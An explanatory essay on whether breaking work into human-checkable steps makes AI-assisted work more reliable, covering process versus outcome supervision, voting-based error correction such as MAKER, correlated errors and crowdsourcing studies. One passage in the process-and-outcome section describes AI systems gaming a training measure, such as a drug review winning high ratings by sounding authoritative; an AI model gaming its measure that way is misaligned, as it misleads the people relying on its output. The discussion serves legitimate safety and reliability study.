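# Does Breaking Work into Understandable Parts Make AI-Assisted Work More Reliable?

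## What does it mean to break work into parts a person can understand?

*Decomposition* means dividing a task into smaller *subtasks* and combining their results into an answer. Researchers in crowdsourcing, which means paying many people online to do small jobs, used it for years to get reliable work from strangers who were working quickly. Developers now apply it to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, by feeding the output of one request into the next. *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 107 papers, 68 on crowdsourcing and 39 on language models, and found that designers in both fields used largely the same building blocks. Crowd workers and language models also share some weaknesses. Both give poor answers, and both do worse when the instructions are long.

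For a person who hands work to an AI, the attraction is that a small piece looks easier to check than a large one.

### A review of forty studies

Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a drug prevents relapse, and about 40 studies are relevant. She can ask an AI for a finished report. This is *unstructured delegation*, in which she hands over the whole task and receives only the result. She can check whether the report is coherent and look up a few references, but she will have a hard time finding out what the AI left out. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) make this complaint in *ReviewPilot* about several AI companies' "deep research" tools, which write reports without recording which studies they excluded or where each figure came from.

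Or she can have the work divided into finding the studies, screening them, extracting the figures, pooling those figures into one estimate, and writing up. Each stage produces something she can look at.

She can check the search by reading its terms and seeing whether it found a trial she already knows about. An omission is serious because, as *PARIS* (2026) points out, no later stage can recover a record the search missed.

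During screening, she can read why each study was excluded. The system that Xue and colleagues built gives a one-sentence reason for every exclusion and names the rule that decided it. When they ran it on two real reviews, the researcher reinstated three excluded records in one and four in the other, which a finished report alone would not have made possible.

Extraction needs more care than it seems to. *MetaRigor* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced how several AI systems handled a review of a stroke treatment. The review needed the number of deaths within 90 days. For one trial, an AI system reported 42 deaths among 178 treated patients and 44 among 174 other patients. Both figures are in the trial report, but they count deaths in hospital. The 90-day figures were 68 of 177 and 71 of 171. A doctor who checked only that the numbers appeared in the trial report would have missed the error.

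She can rerun the pooling because it is arithmetic. But the estimate will still be wrong if a figure entered into it is wrong. In the same stroke review, another system entered 58 events for a trial that had 36, and the 58 went straight into the statistics. Errors can also enter during the write-up, even if every earlier step was correct. In a stripped-down version of their own system, Xie and colleagues logged eight times when the model used a calculator to grade the strength of the evidence. All eight grades were correct, but the model overwrote four of them in its final output.

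The divided version is a *human-understandable decomposition* if the doctor can say what each subtask is for and judge whether its result is right. *Recombination* is putting the subtasks' results together. The *checker* is the person, second model or ordinary program that judges a subtask's result. *Over-reliance* is accepting an AI's wrong output when one's own check could have shown it was wrong, as the doctor would by accepting the in-hospital deaths when a look at the table heading would have exposed the error.

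### Process and outcome

Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun built an argument about AI safety on this idea in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022), an essay for Ought, the research organisation that developed the AI research assistant Elicit. They describe a range of machine-learning systems, with process-based ones at one end and outcome-based ones at the other. A process-based system is made up of "human-understandable task decompositions", and people supervise each step of its reasoning directly. Developers tune an outcome-based system as a whole to score best on the final result.

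People trust an outcome-based system because of its record on similar tasks, and a process-based system because they understand why its steps should work. Stuhlmüller and Byun give the example of the James Webb Space Telescope, which engineers expected to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it.

To build an outcome-based drug reviewer, a developer might collect thousands of finished reviews, have people rate them, and train a model to produce reviews that rate highly. A process-based developer would write down the steps of a review and get each one right separately. Stuhlmüller and Byun sketch such a process for the question of whether to take iron supplements. The system clarifies the question, searches for papers, and checks whether each study addresses the question, is a randomised trial or an analysis of several, and has a tolerable risk of bias. It discards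 the studies that fail and summarises the rest. If none pass, it relaxes the question and searches again. They call this "far from a great process", which is fair, but a reader can see where it is weak and argue about it.

They give two reasons for preferring process. One is that it works where nobody can observe the outcome. Long-range forecasts, policy decisions and theoretical research produce few results to learn from, or produce them decades late. The drug review has a milder version of this problem, since there is no answer key and a decisive new trial could take years. They openly state that this reason holds only if someone can break the long task into short ones that make sense by themselves.

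The other reason is to limit gaming. A capable enough system trained to score well on some measure will find ways to raise the score that have little to do with doing the job. For example, a drug review can win high ratings by sounding authoritative. Steps that a person understands leave less room for this, but they still leave some, because a person's approval of a step is also a measure, and a step can look right without being right. The essay's heading for this argument, "safety by construction", is an overstatement. The text below it says only that we "may be able to avoid" the failure.

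Stuhlmüller and Byun also concede that tuning a whole system end to end will almost always improve it on any single measure, and that the parts soon lose their separate meanings as a result. One reader replied on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, that developers would face strong pressure to tune this way and had little reason to resist. The reader thought modular systems were more likely to survive if they were cheaper, since one general-purpose part can serve many products. Most real systems probably fall between fully modular and fully end-to-end designs. For example, a question-answering program may keep separate steps for searching, extracting and summarising, while its developers tune the search step on ratings of the final answer.

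*Process supervision* means judging or rewarding the steps a system takes to reach an answer, while *outcome supervision* means judging or rewarding only the answer. Either can be used to train a model or to decide whether to believe a result, though training raises separate experimental questions.

### Small is one thing, understandable another

Ought had earlier pursued a more radical version of the idea. *Factored cognition* is the proposal that hard thinking can be done through many small, mostly independent tasks, each needing little context. As a thought experiment, Ought's *Factored Cognition* asks which questions you could answer in 15 minutes at a computer if you could delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes but runs so fast that its answer arrives immediately, and each can delegate to 100 copies of its own, and so on. The workers in this tree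 "don't know the big picture", and people have since tried the arrangement in experiments. The idea appealed partly because small, explicit tasks leave records from which a model can learn to imitate human reasoning.

A decomposition that people can understand need not divide the work nearly so far. The person who screens the doctor's 40 studies may read all 40 abstracts and know exactly what the review is for. A subtask can be small or understandable without being both.

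Suppose a model gives each abstract a relevance score, and one trial gets 0.37. The subtask could hardly be smaller. The doctor even knows its purpose. But she has no way to tell whether 0.37 is right. Pooling, on the other hand, takes in every study at once, and a statistician can explain it and recompute the result in an afternoon. (The doctor may not be able to, so what counts as understandable depends on who is looking.)

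A clear label does not make a part understandable either. Stuhlmüller and Byun discuss MuZero, a program that learned to play chess, Go and shogi at expert level. One of its three components looks like a model of the game, since it takes a position and a move and returns the next position. But all three were trained together to win, so what passes between them need not correspond to anything a player would recognise.

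Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, raise a similar doubt about written reasoning. When a model writes out its reasoning and then answers, nobody can verify that the answer depended on the reasoning. Dividing the work into two requests can settle this. If the second request contains only the written reasoning, with no other information from which the model could solve the task, then the reasoning must have played a part in the answer.

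*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes dividing work until the result of each part can be verified. Under its "contract-first decomposition", the system delegates a subtask only when there is a precise way to verify the result. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the system divides the subtask again. This is a better stopping rule than size, but it assumes that dividing a subtask makes it easier to verify, which may be false for matters of taste or overall judgement.

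### How one decomposition differs from another

Two teams could both say that they "broke the review into steps" and have done quite different things.

Ways of breaking up work may differ in who divides the task. A designer can fix the stages in advance, or the system can choose them as it goes. In Turkomatic, a crowdsourcing system that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe, the workers themselves kept splitting a job into simpler jobs until another worker judged each piece to be worth a set price.

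Xie and colleagues use a language model for subtasks that require reading in context, such as deciding whether a trial's patients match the question, and use ordinary programs for arithmetic and fixed rules.

The choice of checker matters because workers and checkers can make *correlated errors*, meaning they tend to be wrong on the same items. If two copies of one model both exclude the same good trial, their agreement is weak evidence that the exclusion was right. For this reason Xie and colleagues have two different models screen each record independently. On titles and abstracts the mixed pair scored 67.6% on F1, a measure that penalises both missed studies and wrong inclusions. Two copies of one model scored 62.3%, and two copies of the other scored 22.9%. The gap between 67.6% and 62.3% is more informative, since the 22.9% may just reflect a model that screens badly. Checkers also differ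 in what they know. When Reppert and colleagues checked their system's steps, they always had the correct answers. The doctor doesn't have them, and can judge a step only by examining the step itself.

The next difference is context. *Context loss* covers errors that arise because whoever does or checks a subtask lacks information held elsewhere in the task. A worker who sees a table of deaths but not the instruction to record 90-day deaths can copy the wrong row. Reppert and colleagues measured an example in an early version of Elicit, which picked the single most relevant paragraph of a trial report and answered from that. It made 64 mistakes when asked how well patients had kept to their treatment. In 51 of them, it wrongly answered that the paper did not mention this. The chosen paragraph did not mention it in any of those 51 cases, so the model had read correctly what it received. When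 it was given the right passages, its accuracy rose from 53% to 77%. The models were weak by present standards, but the researchers could diagnose the problem only because finding the passage and reading it were separate steps.

The last stage is to recombine the results. A formula can average them, a vote can settle disagreements, or a model can write everything up. A stricter method is the *weakest-link rule*, which rejects a whole argument or result if any one of its steps is wrong. Medical reviewers use a similar rule when they grade a trial for bias in five areas and rate the whole trial "high risk" if any one area is. The rule suits a chain in which each step depends on the one before, but it suits the pooled estimate less well because one misread study out of 40 may barely change the average.

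### What a study can measure, and what makes a comparison fair

"More reliable" can mean that the final answer is right more often, or that people catch a larger share of the errors. Both take time and effort, so that is a third thing to measure. Any one of the three can change without the others changing.

Xue and colleagues compared their staged system with a single prompt to the same model for extracting facts from papers about epidemics. With one model, F1 rose only from 0.771 to 0.788, but the share of values that were both correct and backed by a quotation actually present in the paper rose from 0.528 to 0.713. Readers could therefore look up the supporting passage for far more of the correct values. The cost rose from $0.0025 to $0.0030 a paper, excluding the cost of writing the coding rules. These figures don't measure whether readers would then find more of the wrong values.

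To measure the share of errors detected, a researcher has to know where the errors are, either by planting them or by using an answer key, and should count false alarms too. Agreement between checkers is a poor substitute, because two checkers can make the same mistake and it will count as a success. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) presents an AI system that runs a meta-analysis, and reports that a model from a different company agreed with 90% of the 30 screening decisions it audited. That figure would include any paper that both models misjudged in the same way. Human checkpoints need the same scrutiny. *meta-pipe* (2026) describes a review system that stops at five points for a person's approval, and says that whether this oversight improves or degrades accuracy is still an empirical question.

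Delegating a task takes money, computing, waiting time and the checker's attention. Tomašev and colleagues also count the overhead of specifying, negotiating and verifying the work. If a task is easy enough, this overhead exceeds the task's value, and it makes more sense to do the task without delegating it.

Ignoring total effort also distorts a study's other two measures. Divided work usually takes more effort overall. If five people spend two hours each on the doctor's review and do better than one person who spent two hours, the extra hours alone may explain the difference. A fair comparison would give the one person ten hours. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) raised this objection in *Reasoning in Token Economies* against a range of elaborate methods for getting language models to reason. Given comparable computing, the simple method of asking one model the same question many times and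 taking the most common answer frequently beat them.

*Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) measures the distortion. A single attempt by one model scored 64.3% on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A debate among several copies raised the score by 5.7 percentage points, and a layered mixture of models raised it by 7.1. But repeated sampling from one model, using a comparable amount of computing, raised it by 4.4 points, which leaves a gain of 1.3 points for debate and 2.7 for the mixture. Several models work on the whole question in these methods, so they are not strictly decompositions, but the same adjustment for computing applies. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, found that single models matched or beat teams using the same amount of computing on questions that require linking several facts.

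Equal budgets are hard to arrange. Xie and colleagues allowed every system 1,800 seconds for each stage, but only some of the systems could use that time to revise their own output. When people do the checking, their time should count toward the budget too. If one doctor gets an hour to review five intermediate results, the doctor who receives only the finished report should also get an hour, and access to the same 40 studies.

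## Why should small, checked parts produce fewer errors?

Suppose a job takes 100 steps, each step has a 1% chance of going wrong, and one wrong step spoils the result. The chance that all 100 steps go right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. At the same error rate, the chance of every step going right is 90% for 10 steps and 0.004% for 1,000 steps (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026, *The Six Sigma Agent*).

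Dividing the job does not by itself change the chance of success. If a hundred workers each do one step with a 1% error rate, the chance that all 100 steps are right is still 37%. Checking each step before the next one begins raises that chance. If a checker catches 80% of the errors and the worker then redoes those steps correctly, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of success rises to about 82%. If the redone steps also go wrong 1% of the time, the chance is 81%.

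The timing of the check matters a lot. Suppose the checker looks only at the finished job, catches 80% of bad results, and sends the worker back to the beginning each time it catches one. Then 74% of the accepted results are right, and the worker does about 203 steps on average, compared with 101 when each step is checked. For a job of 1,000 steps, checking each step gives a 13.5% chance of success, while checking only at the end gives 0.02%. A final check may also be harder to do well. In the doctor's drug review, a wrong count of deaths appears next to the trial's name in the extraction table, but after pooling it is hidden in an average. However, checking each step of the 100-step job takes 100 checks instead of about two.

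False alarms also lower the success rate, because redoing a good step creates a new chance to get it wrong. If the checker rejects 10% of the good steps as well, and nobody checks the redone versions, success over 100 steps drops from 81% to about 74%.

Multiplying the success rates of each step assumes that errors are independent from one step to the next, which they rarely are. *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026), a pilot study of AI agents that work out value-added tax, notes that a wrong classification at the start can bias later decisions about jurisdiction, rate and exemption. Real success rates can therefore be higher or lower than this calculation gives. If all the failures fall on the same 1% of difficult jobs, 99% of jobs succeed, however many steps they have. Mistakes in handing work from one agent to another lower the rate.

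The error rate may also change as the work goes on. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) cites an experiment in which a language model's accuracy per step fell over a long task, partly because mistakes already in its text made further mistakes more likely. Dividing the work can then help even without a checker, because the model can start each step without the earlier mistakes in its text. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found some support for this in tests on long puzzles. Models generally did better when each move was a separate request than when they were asked for the whole solution at once or for as many moves as they could manage. GPT-5.2 was an exception, as it did better on the larger puzzles when it worked in longer stretches.

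### The two watchmakers

In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon gave an early version of the argument as a story about two watchmakers. Hora and Tempus both make watches of about 1,000 parts, and both stop work whenever a customer calls. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls to pieces when he puts it down. Hora builds stable sub-assemblies of about ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch. When a call interrupts him, he loses only the assembly he is working on, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

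Simon supposed a 1% chance of interruption each time a watchmaker adds a part. At that rate, Tempus finishes a watch in 44 of every million attempts. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch (100 small ones, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), but he finishes nine out of every ten he starts. Tempus loses about 100 parts' worth of work per interruption, and Hora loses about five. Simon multiplied these ratios and concluded that Tempus takes about four thousand times as long as Hora to make a watch.

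An exact calculation shows that Tempus needs about two thousand times as many additions per watch as Hora, roughly 2.3 million compared with about 1,174. Simon's estimate was higher because he in effect counted only five additions for each of Hora's attempts, although nine in ten succeed and take ten. The difference doesn't affect the argument, and Simon warned against taking the estimate seriously for the question he cared about, how quickly complex organisms could evolve from simple ones. Hora's method also adds a little work, because he has to join the sub-assemblies. Even without interruptions, he would need 1,110 operations to put together 1,000 parts.

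Errors are harder to notice in most intellectual work than in watchmaking. When the phone rings, Tempus can see that his watch has fallen apart, but an AI system that copies the wrong row of a table carries on, and the review looks as sound as before. Hora's finished sub-assemblies are safe because they hold together physically, while a finished subtask is safe only if somebody or something has checked it.

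### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues describe MAKER, a system they built to divide work about as finely, and check it about as thoroughly, as possible. They tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of different-sized disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 20 disks take 1,048,575. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a summary by Cognizant, whose lab built MAKER, reports that leading models had earlier failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves.

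MAKER uses a separate model call for each move. The model receives the rules, a fixed procedure, the current position and the previous move, but none of the earlier history. The procedure is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that does not involve it. The model returns its move and the new position.

An ordinary program then discards any reply that is in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. It doesn't try to repair these replies, because excessive length or bad formatting often means the model's reasoning went wrong before it reached its answer. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly 0.1% for shorter ones.

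Each remaining reply counts as a vote, and the system checks answers by agreement among these repeated attempts by the same model. It collects votes until one answer leads every other by k votes, then passes the winning position to the next call.

How large does k have to be? Let p be the chance that a single reply is right, and suppose that all wrong replies give the same wrong answer, so that the right answer has a single rival. The right answer then wins the vote with probability

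1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

When voting stops as soon as one answer is k votes ahead, the odds that the right answer wins are the odds that a single reply is right, raised to the power k. This is a standard result about gamblers who play until one of them is ahead by a set amount. Swapping right and wrong votes in any run that ends with the right answer k ahead gives a run that ends with the wrong answer k ahead. The original run has k more right votes and k fewer wrong ones, so it is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely, where p is the chance that a single reply is right. This ratio is the same for every such pair of runs, so it is also the odds that the right answer wins the vote.

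With p = 0.99 those odds are 99 to 1 for a single reply, and every extra vote of lead multiplies them by 99. Over the whole puzzle this gives:

| Required lead (k) | Chance that a move goes wrong | Expected wrong moves in 1,048,575 | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 10,486 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | 107 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 1.08 | 34% |
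| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 0.01 | 99% |

Raising the required lead, k, from three votes to four increases the average number of votes per move only from about 3.1 to 4.1. A lead of five would give a 90% chance of getting through a billion moves without an error. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. These calculations assume that all wrong replies give the same answer, which is pessimistic because wrong replies that scatter over several answers rarely give any one of them a lead.

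The formula also shows why the steps are so small. At a 1% error rate, a reply that covered 1,000 moves would be entirely correct about 43 times in a million. The system would need about 23,000 replies, on average, to get one correct one, which is the same problem Tempus had. Dividing the task makes right answers common enough for voting to identify them, even though the model is no better at moving disks.

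Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured the error rates of nine models on sampled moves, and projected the k and the cost each would need for a 95% chance of a perfect solution. OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-mini got 0.22% of moves wrong at its better setting, and needed k = 3 at a projected cost of about $3,500. The open model gpt-oss-20B got 3.6% wrong and needed k = 6, but it was so cheap to run that its projected cost was only $1,700. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 18% wrong, and needed k = 12 at a projected cost of $71,200. The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, got every move wrong, so no number of votes could have produced a correct solution.

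They chose GPT-4.1-mini because OpenAI's service was more dependable than the one hosting the open model. With k = 3, the model made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. The formula gives a 99% chance of an error-free run when the error rate is 0.22%.

This puzzle can be solved without language models. Pushkin and Abbé mention an earlier finding that models that fail to write out the moves can write a short program that produces all of them. MAKER is interesting because it tested the arithmetic, and the results agreed with it.

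### When every voter makes the same mistake

Voting favors the answer voters are most likely to give, whether or not it is right. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) proves that as the number of independent votes grows, the right answer's chance of winning approaches 100% if voters are more likely to give it than any other single answer, and 0% if some wrong answer is more likely.

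The same rule applies to checkers. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), a model judged the work of coding agents against lists of criteria. On 80.2% of the criteria, a single judgement was more likely right than wrong, and voting helped. On the other 19.8%, accuracy fell from 10.5% with one vote to 4.4% with five and zero with nine. The zero was guaranteed, because the same nine judgements determined which group each criterion fell into. The overall score, which is better evidence, rose with the first few votes and then declined.

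*Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) reports a larger loss among models that checked the steps of mathematical solutions. On one measure, gpt-oss-20B fell from 76.3% to 32.0% with voting. If the measure is plain accuracy, voting alone can't have caused this drop. When 24% of single judgements are wrong, wrong judgements can form a majority on at most about 47% of the items, which would leave at least 53% right. The paper's explanation, that voting reinforces a consistently wrong rule of thumb, is sound, but something else probably also changed between the two conditions.

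A task can have a low average error rate and still contain a few steps that mislead every voter, which is the extreme case of correlated errors. Suppose 0.1% of the steps in a job are like this, and the voters always get the other steps right. Adding more votes makes no difference, and a job of 1,000 steps succeeds about 37% of the time, the same as a job of 100 steps with a 1% error rate per step and no checker.

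GPT-4.1-mini had an error rate of 0.22%. Voting would work if every move had a 0.22% chance of going wrong, but not if the model always failed on the same 0.22% of moves, which would be about 2,300 moves in the full puzzle. Meyerson and colleagues tested this by having the model try 10,000 random moves twice. No move went wrong both times, whereas about 22 would have if the model always failed on the same moves.

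The clean result on 10,000 moves was reassuring, but it was still compatible with up to about three hopeless moves in every 10,000, or about 300 in the whole puzzle. Only the full run could show whether there were any. It succeeded, although one move took 18 rounds of voting. In the wrong replies to that move, the model had mistaken the bottom disk on a peg for the top one. The rule for discarding replies helped here too, since without it the first two votes were both wrong on many more moves than chance would explain.

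Between full independence and identical mistakes, statisticians measure the tendency to err together as a correlation, ρ, which runs from 0 for independent errors to 1 for voters who are always wrong on the same items. *SoK* (2026), a survey of economic infrastructure for AI agents, gives the number of independent voters to which n correlated ones are equivalent:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.1, ten voters are equivalent to about five independent ones, and an unlimited number are equivalent to only ten. *SoK* also proves that if each voter is wrong a fraction e of the time, the majority can remain wrong at least ρ × e of the time, however many voters are added.

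This is a serious problem for the main claim in *The Six Sigma Agent*, which is that dividing business tasks and voting on each part cut errors from 5% to 3.4 per million. The paper is by Patel and colleagues at Lyzr, a company that sells AI agents. In their breakdown, splitting the tasks alone left the error rate at 5.0%, and adding a vote among five attempts at each part reduced it to 0.11%. These figures appear to have been calculated rather than measured, because 0.11% is almost exactly what the formula for five independent voters gives, and 3.4 per million is the industrial quality standard in the paper's title. Measuring a rate that low would take millions of actions.

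They also estimate the correlation between models from different companies at about 0.08. By their formula for correlated voters, the error rate could then be as high as 0.4%, or 4,000 per million. By the same formula, a design with 13 voters can tolerate only a correlation below 0.0001. They give the limit as 0.99, apparently because of a slip in the algebra.

A model's answers to the same question can be so correlated that asking it repeatedly yields very little new information. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), language models stood in for individual voters in elections. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, and Meta's Llama did so for 84–90%. Five runs were no more accurate than one, within statistical error.

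Using different models does not reliably solve the problem. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. This comparison is slightly unfair to voting, since a user would have to know beforehand which model was best. At least one of the 15 models had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but the vote did not always select it.

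Voters can also make the same error because they share an input. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) makes this point about pipelines of AI agents, where voting among copies of the last agent cannot remove an error that all of them received from an earlier stage. If three copies of a model pool the drug trials starting from the same wrong count of deaths, they will agree on the wrong estimate.

### A short puzzle that defeats the vote

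Pushkin and Abbé tried the step-by-step vote on a less uniform puzzle, Checkers Jumping. The puzzle starts with n red checkers and n blue ones in a row, separated by an empty cell, and the player has to swap the two colours by sliding and jumping. The solution takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is 143 for n = 11 and 195 for n = 13. As in the Hanoi experiment, the models received the winning strategy and made one move per call.

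Voting failed within 200 moves. When an answer needed a three-vote lead to win, OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle in 76% of runs at n = 11, 16% at n = 12 and none at n = 13.

Without voting, o4-mini solved 14% of runs at n = 11, an average error of about 1.4% per move. If every move had been equally risky, requiring a lead of three votes would have raised the success rate above 99.9%. The actual rate was only 76%, because the errors were concentrated on a few hard moves. At n = 12 and above, o4-mini got some of these moves wrong more than half the time, so extra votes made failure more likely. In the Towers of Hanoi, its error rate was at most 8% on every move for puzzles of up to 12 disks.

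This happened because the model usually chose the right move but wrote down the new position incorrectly, for example by leaving out one red checker from a long row of identical red checkers. This mistake rarely occurs in Hanoi because the disks have different numbers. Pushkin and Abbé suspect that numbering the checkers would help, but they haven't tested it. If they are right, the problem is more in how the position is written than in the puzzle itself, and a designer could fix it without changing the voting rule.

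Their own remedy, LEAD, gives the model slightly more to do at a time. When several one-move replies disagree, the system asks for the next eight moves, starting from the current position and also from the one before it. It keeps only the forecasts that match the moves already made and chooses the current move by a vote among them. This helps because a move that is hard when requested on its own can be easy in the middle of a sequence. GPT-5.2 got its hardest move at n = 15 right half the time when asked for it directly, and every time when it started two moves earlier.

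With LEAD, o4-mini solved the puzzle in 100%, 56% and 76% of runs at n = 11, 12 and 13, but produced four to five times as much text as it did with simple voting. The system looks ahead only when the quick replies disagree, so it can still miss an error that they all share. On the largest puzzle that GPT-5.2 attempted, unanimous wrong votes were so common that Pushkin and Abbé had to raise the number of quick replies from 17 to 70 to get a dissenting one.

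The hard moves differed considerably between models, so a mix of models voting might do better on this puzzle. The results on Colombian law are a reason not to assume the same for other tasks.

### Who supplies the steps?

In both puzzles the researchers gave the models a complete strategy, and it was obvious what counted as one step. Meyerson and colleagues took the definition of a step as given. They distinguish *execution* (following a plan) from *insight* (coming up with one), and MAKER tested only execution. Cognizant likewise describes it as the execution of "a known plan".

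Meyerson and colleagues also ran a small preliminary experiment in which models divided the problem themselves. Some model calls proposed ways to split a multiplication problem in two, others voted on the proposals, and the system repeated this until the pieces were simple enough to answer. It multiplied five-digit numbers without error and got about 95% of six-digit multiplications right. But multiplication has a well-known method and exact answers, so the result is little evidence of how well models would plan a drug review. Meyerson and colleagues leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can divide in this way.

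Voting also requires a program that can tell when two answers are the same. Disk moves can be compared exactly, but two written summaries of a trial will almost never match word for word. Patel and colleagues therefore convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group the answers whose numbers are close. In their example, "$5M" and "$5,000,000" should count as one vote. But this method may also group answers that disagree, such as two sentences about the same stroke trial, one reporting 42 deaths among the treated patients and the other 68.

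## Do people work more accurately when a task is cut into small parts?

Dividing a job can improve accuracy even without a checker, if people find a small step easier to get right. In *Break It Down*, Cheng, Teevan and colleagues (2015) tested this on 110 online workers.

### One worker, smaller steps

Each worker did one kind of task four times, whole and divided, with and without interruptions, in random order.

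Forty-two people added up the ten prices on a receipt. In the whole version they saw the receipt and entered the total. In the divided version they saw one price at a time and added it to a running total. Another 28 people sorted seven lines of text, each containing ten numbers, by how many were odd. They either dragged the lines into order or compared them two at a time, with a sorting program using the comparisons to order the lines. The remaining 40 transcribed about 30 seconds of an audiobook, either as one clip or as five shorter clips split at natural pauses.

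The same person did every part of a divided task, so any gain came from how the work was structured, not from a specialist's help or a second opinion.

Workers made fewer errors with the divided version of all three tasks. For receipts without interruptions, the statistical model's estimated chance of a wrong total was about 10% for the whole version and 5% for the divided one. If each receipt takes ten additions and errors are independent, the error rate per addition fell from about 1% to 0.5%. The receipt result alone is weak evidence, because the standard error on that five-point drop is also five points. The strong result (p < 0.001) comes from pooling the three tasks, although Cheng and colleagues scored receipts by wrong totals, sorting by how far each submitted order was from the right one, and transcription by the rate of wrong words.

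The researchers' explanation is that the divided format has people record on screen some of what they would otherwise keep in their heads. Someone adding up a whole receipt may have to remember the running total, while the divided version makes them type it. The divided format also makes everyone use the same method, whereas people who choose their own tend to pick a faster, less accurate one.

The extra accuracy took extra time, but it is unclear how much, because the paper gives two figures for uninterrupted receipts. According to the text, dividing the task added about 42 seconds, but the coefficient in the regression table is 18.9 seconds. The base was 55 seconds, so the increase was about three quarters by the first figure and a third by the second. Sorting also took significantly longer. A standard sorting program needs 13 or 14 comparisons on average to order seven lines, so a worker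 looks at each line about four times. Transcription did not take significantly longer, probably because people who had the whole clip were already dividing it themselves, starting or stopping it about five times on average.

The experiment had no group that spent the same extra time on the whole receipt, for example by adding it up again, so it can't separate the effect of small steps from the effect of working more slowly.

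The interruptions were a mild version of the telephone calls in Simon's story of the watchmakers. Eight times during a task, a sum popped up and the worker had to solve it before going on. Interruptions slowed people down when they were adding up a whole receipt. Across all three tasks, there was only weak evidence that dividing the work reduced this slowdown (p = 0.10), and interruptions had no detectable effect on errors whether or not the work was divided.

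On average, 77% of the workers found the divided version easier. They also rated its mental workload 6% to 9% lower, depending on the task. Cheng and colleagues doubt that these benefits would hold for tasks of every size. Someone sorting only three lines could keep them all in mind and might gain nothing from comparing them in pairs.

### Find, fix and verify

A receipt has one correct total. Editing a paragraph is more open-ended, and a worker can do far too little or far too much. Bernstein, Little and colleagues (2010), in *Soylent*, ran into both problems when they built an add-in for Microsoft Word that sent a writer's text to paid strangers for shortening or proofreading. The strangers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. (Amazon closed it on September 30, 2026, according to CloudResearch's *Connect*, a page advertising a competing service.)

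About 30% of workers' answers to open-ended tasks were poor. One worker, asked to proofread a paragraph full of mistakes, corrected the spelling of a single word, the only one a web browser would have underlined. Another, asked to reword a phrase, put ten synonyms for "dominant" into the same sentence.

Bernstein and colleagues responded by dividing the work into three stages, which they called Find-Fix-Verify. For shortening a paragraph, it works like this:

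1. In the Find stage, about ten workers each mark at least one phrase or sentence that could be shorter. The system keeps the passages that at least 20% of them marked.
2. In the Fix stage, three to five workers rewrite each of those passages. They can read the whole paragraph, but can edit only the sentences that contain the passage. They also vote on whether to delete it altogether.
3. In the Verify stage, three to five new workers see the rewrites in random order, with the changes highlighted, and flag the bad ones. A majority vote removes a rewrite.

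A worker who both found and fixed problems could choose the easiest one and ignore the rest. Once other people have marked a passage, even a lazy worker has to deal with it. Separating the stages also lets the system group rewrites of the same problem and offer them as alternatives. The system bars workers from verifying any paragraph they helped rewrite, so nobody can approve their own bad edit.

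The last stage, verification, reduced the share of ungrammatical rewrites in the shortening test by about a third. Workers produced 126 rewrites, of which 37 (29%) were ungrammatical. Voters removed 19 of those 37, but they also removed 15 grammatical ones. Of the 92 rewrites that remained, 18 (20%) were ungrammatical. The voters misjudged 26% of the rewrites, barely below the writers' own error rate of 29%.

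Verification worked better for proofreading than for shortening. Bernstein and colleagues ran the system on five texts in which they had counted 49 errors. Workers marked passages containing 33 of them, and the final text corrected 29, even though 28 of the 62 corrections that workers suggested were ungrammatical. This may be because voters in proofreading picked the best of several corrections, so one good option was enough. In shortening, they had to judge every rewrite, because the writer would see all the ones that passed.

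The four errors that workers marked but didn't correct were each in a passage with at least one other error. Workers fixed the more noticeable mistake and moved on. Dividing the task was meant to control this laziness, but it still occurred within a single subtask.

Word's grammar checker found 15 of the 49 errors, and the crowd and the program together found 40, so the two had only eight in common. If they had caught errors independently, they would have had about ten in common. Their misses were therefore barely correlated, unlike the mistakes of the language models tested on Colombian law.

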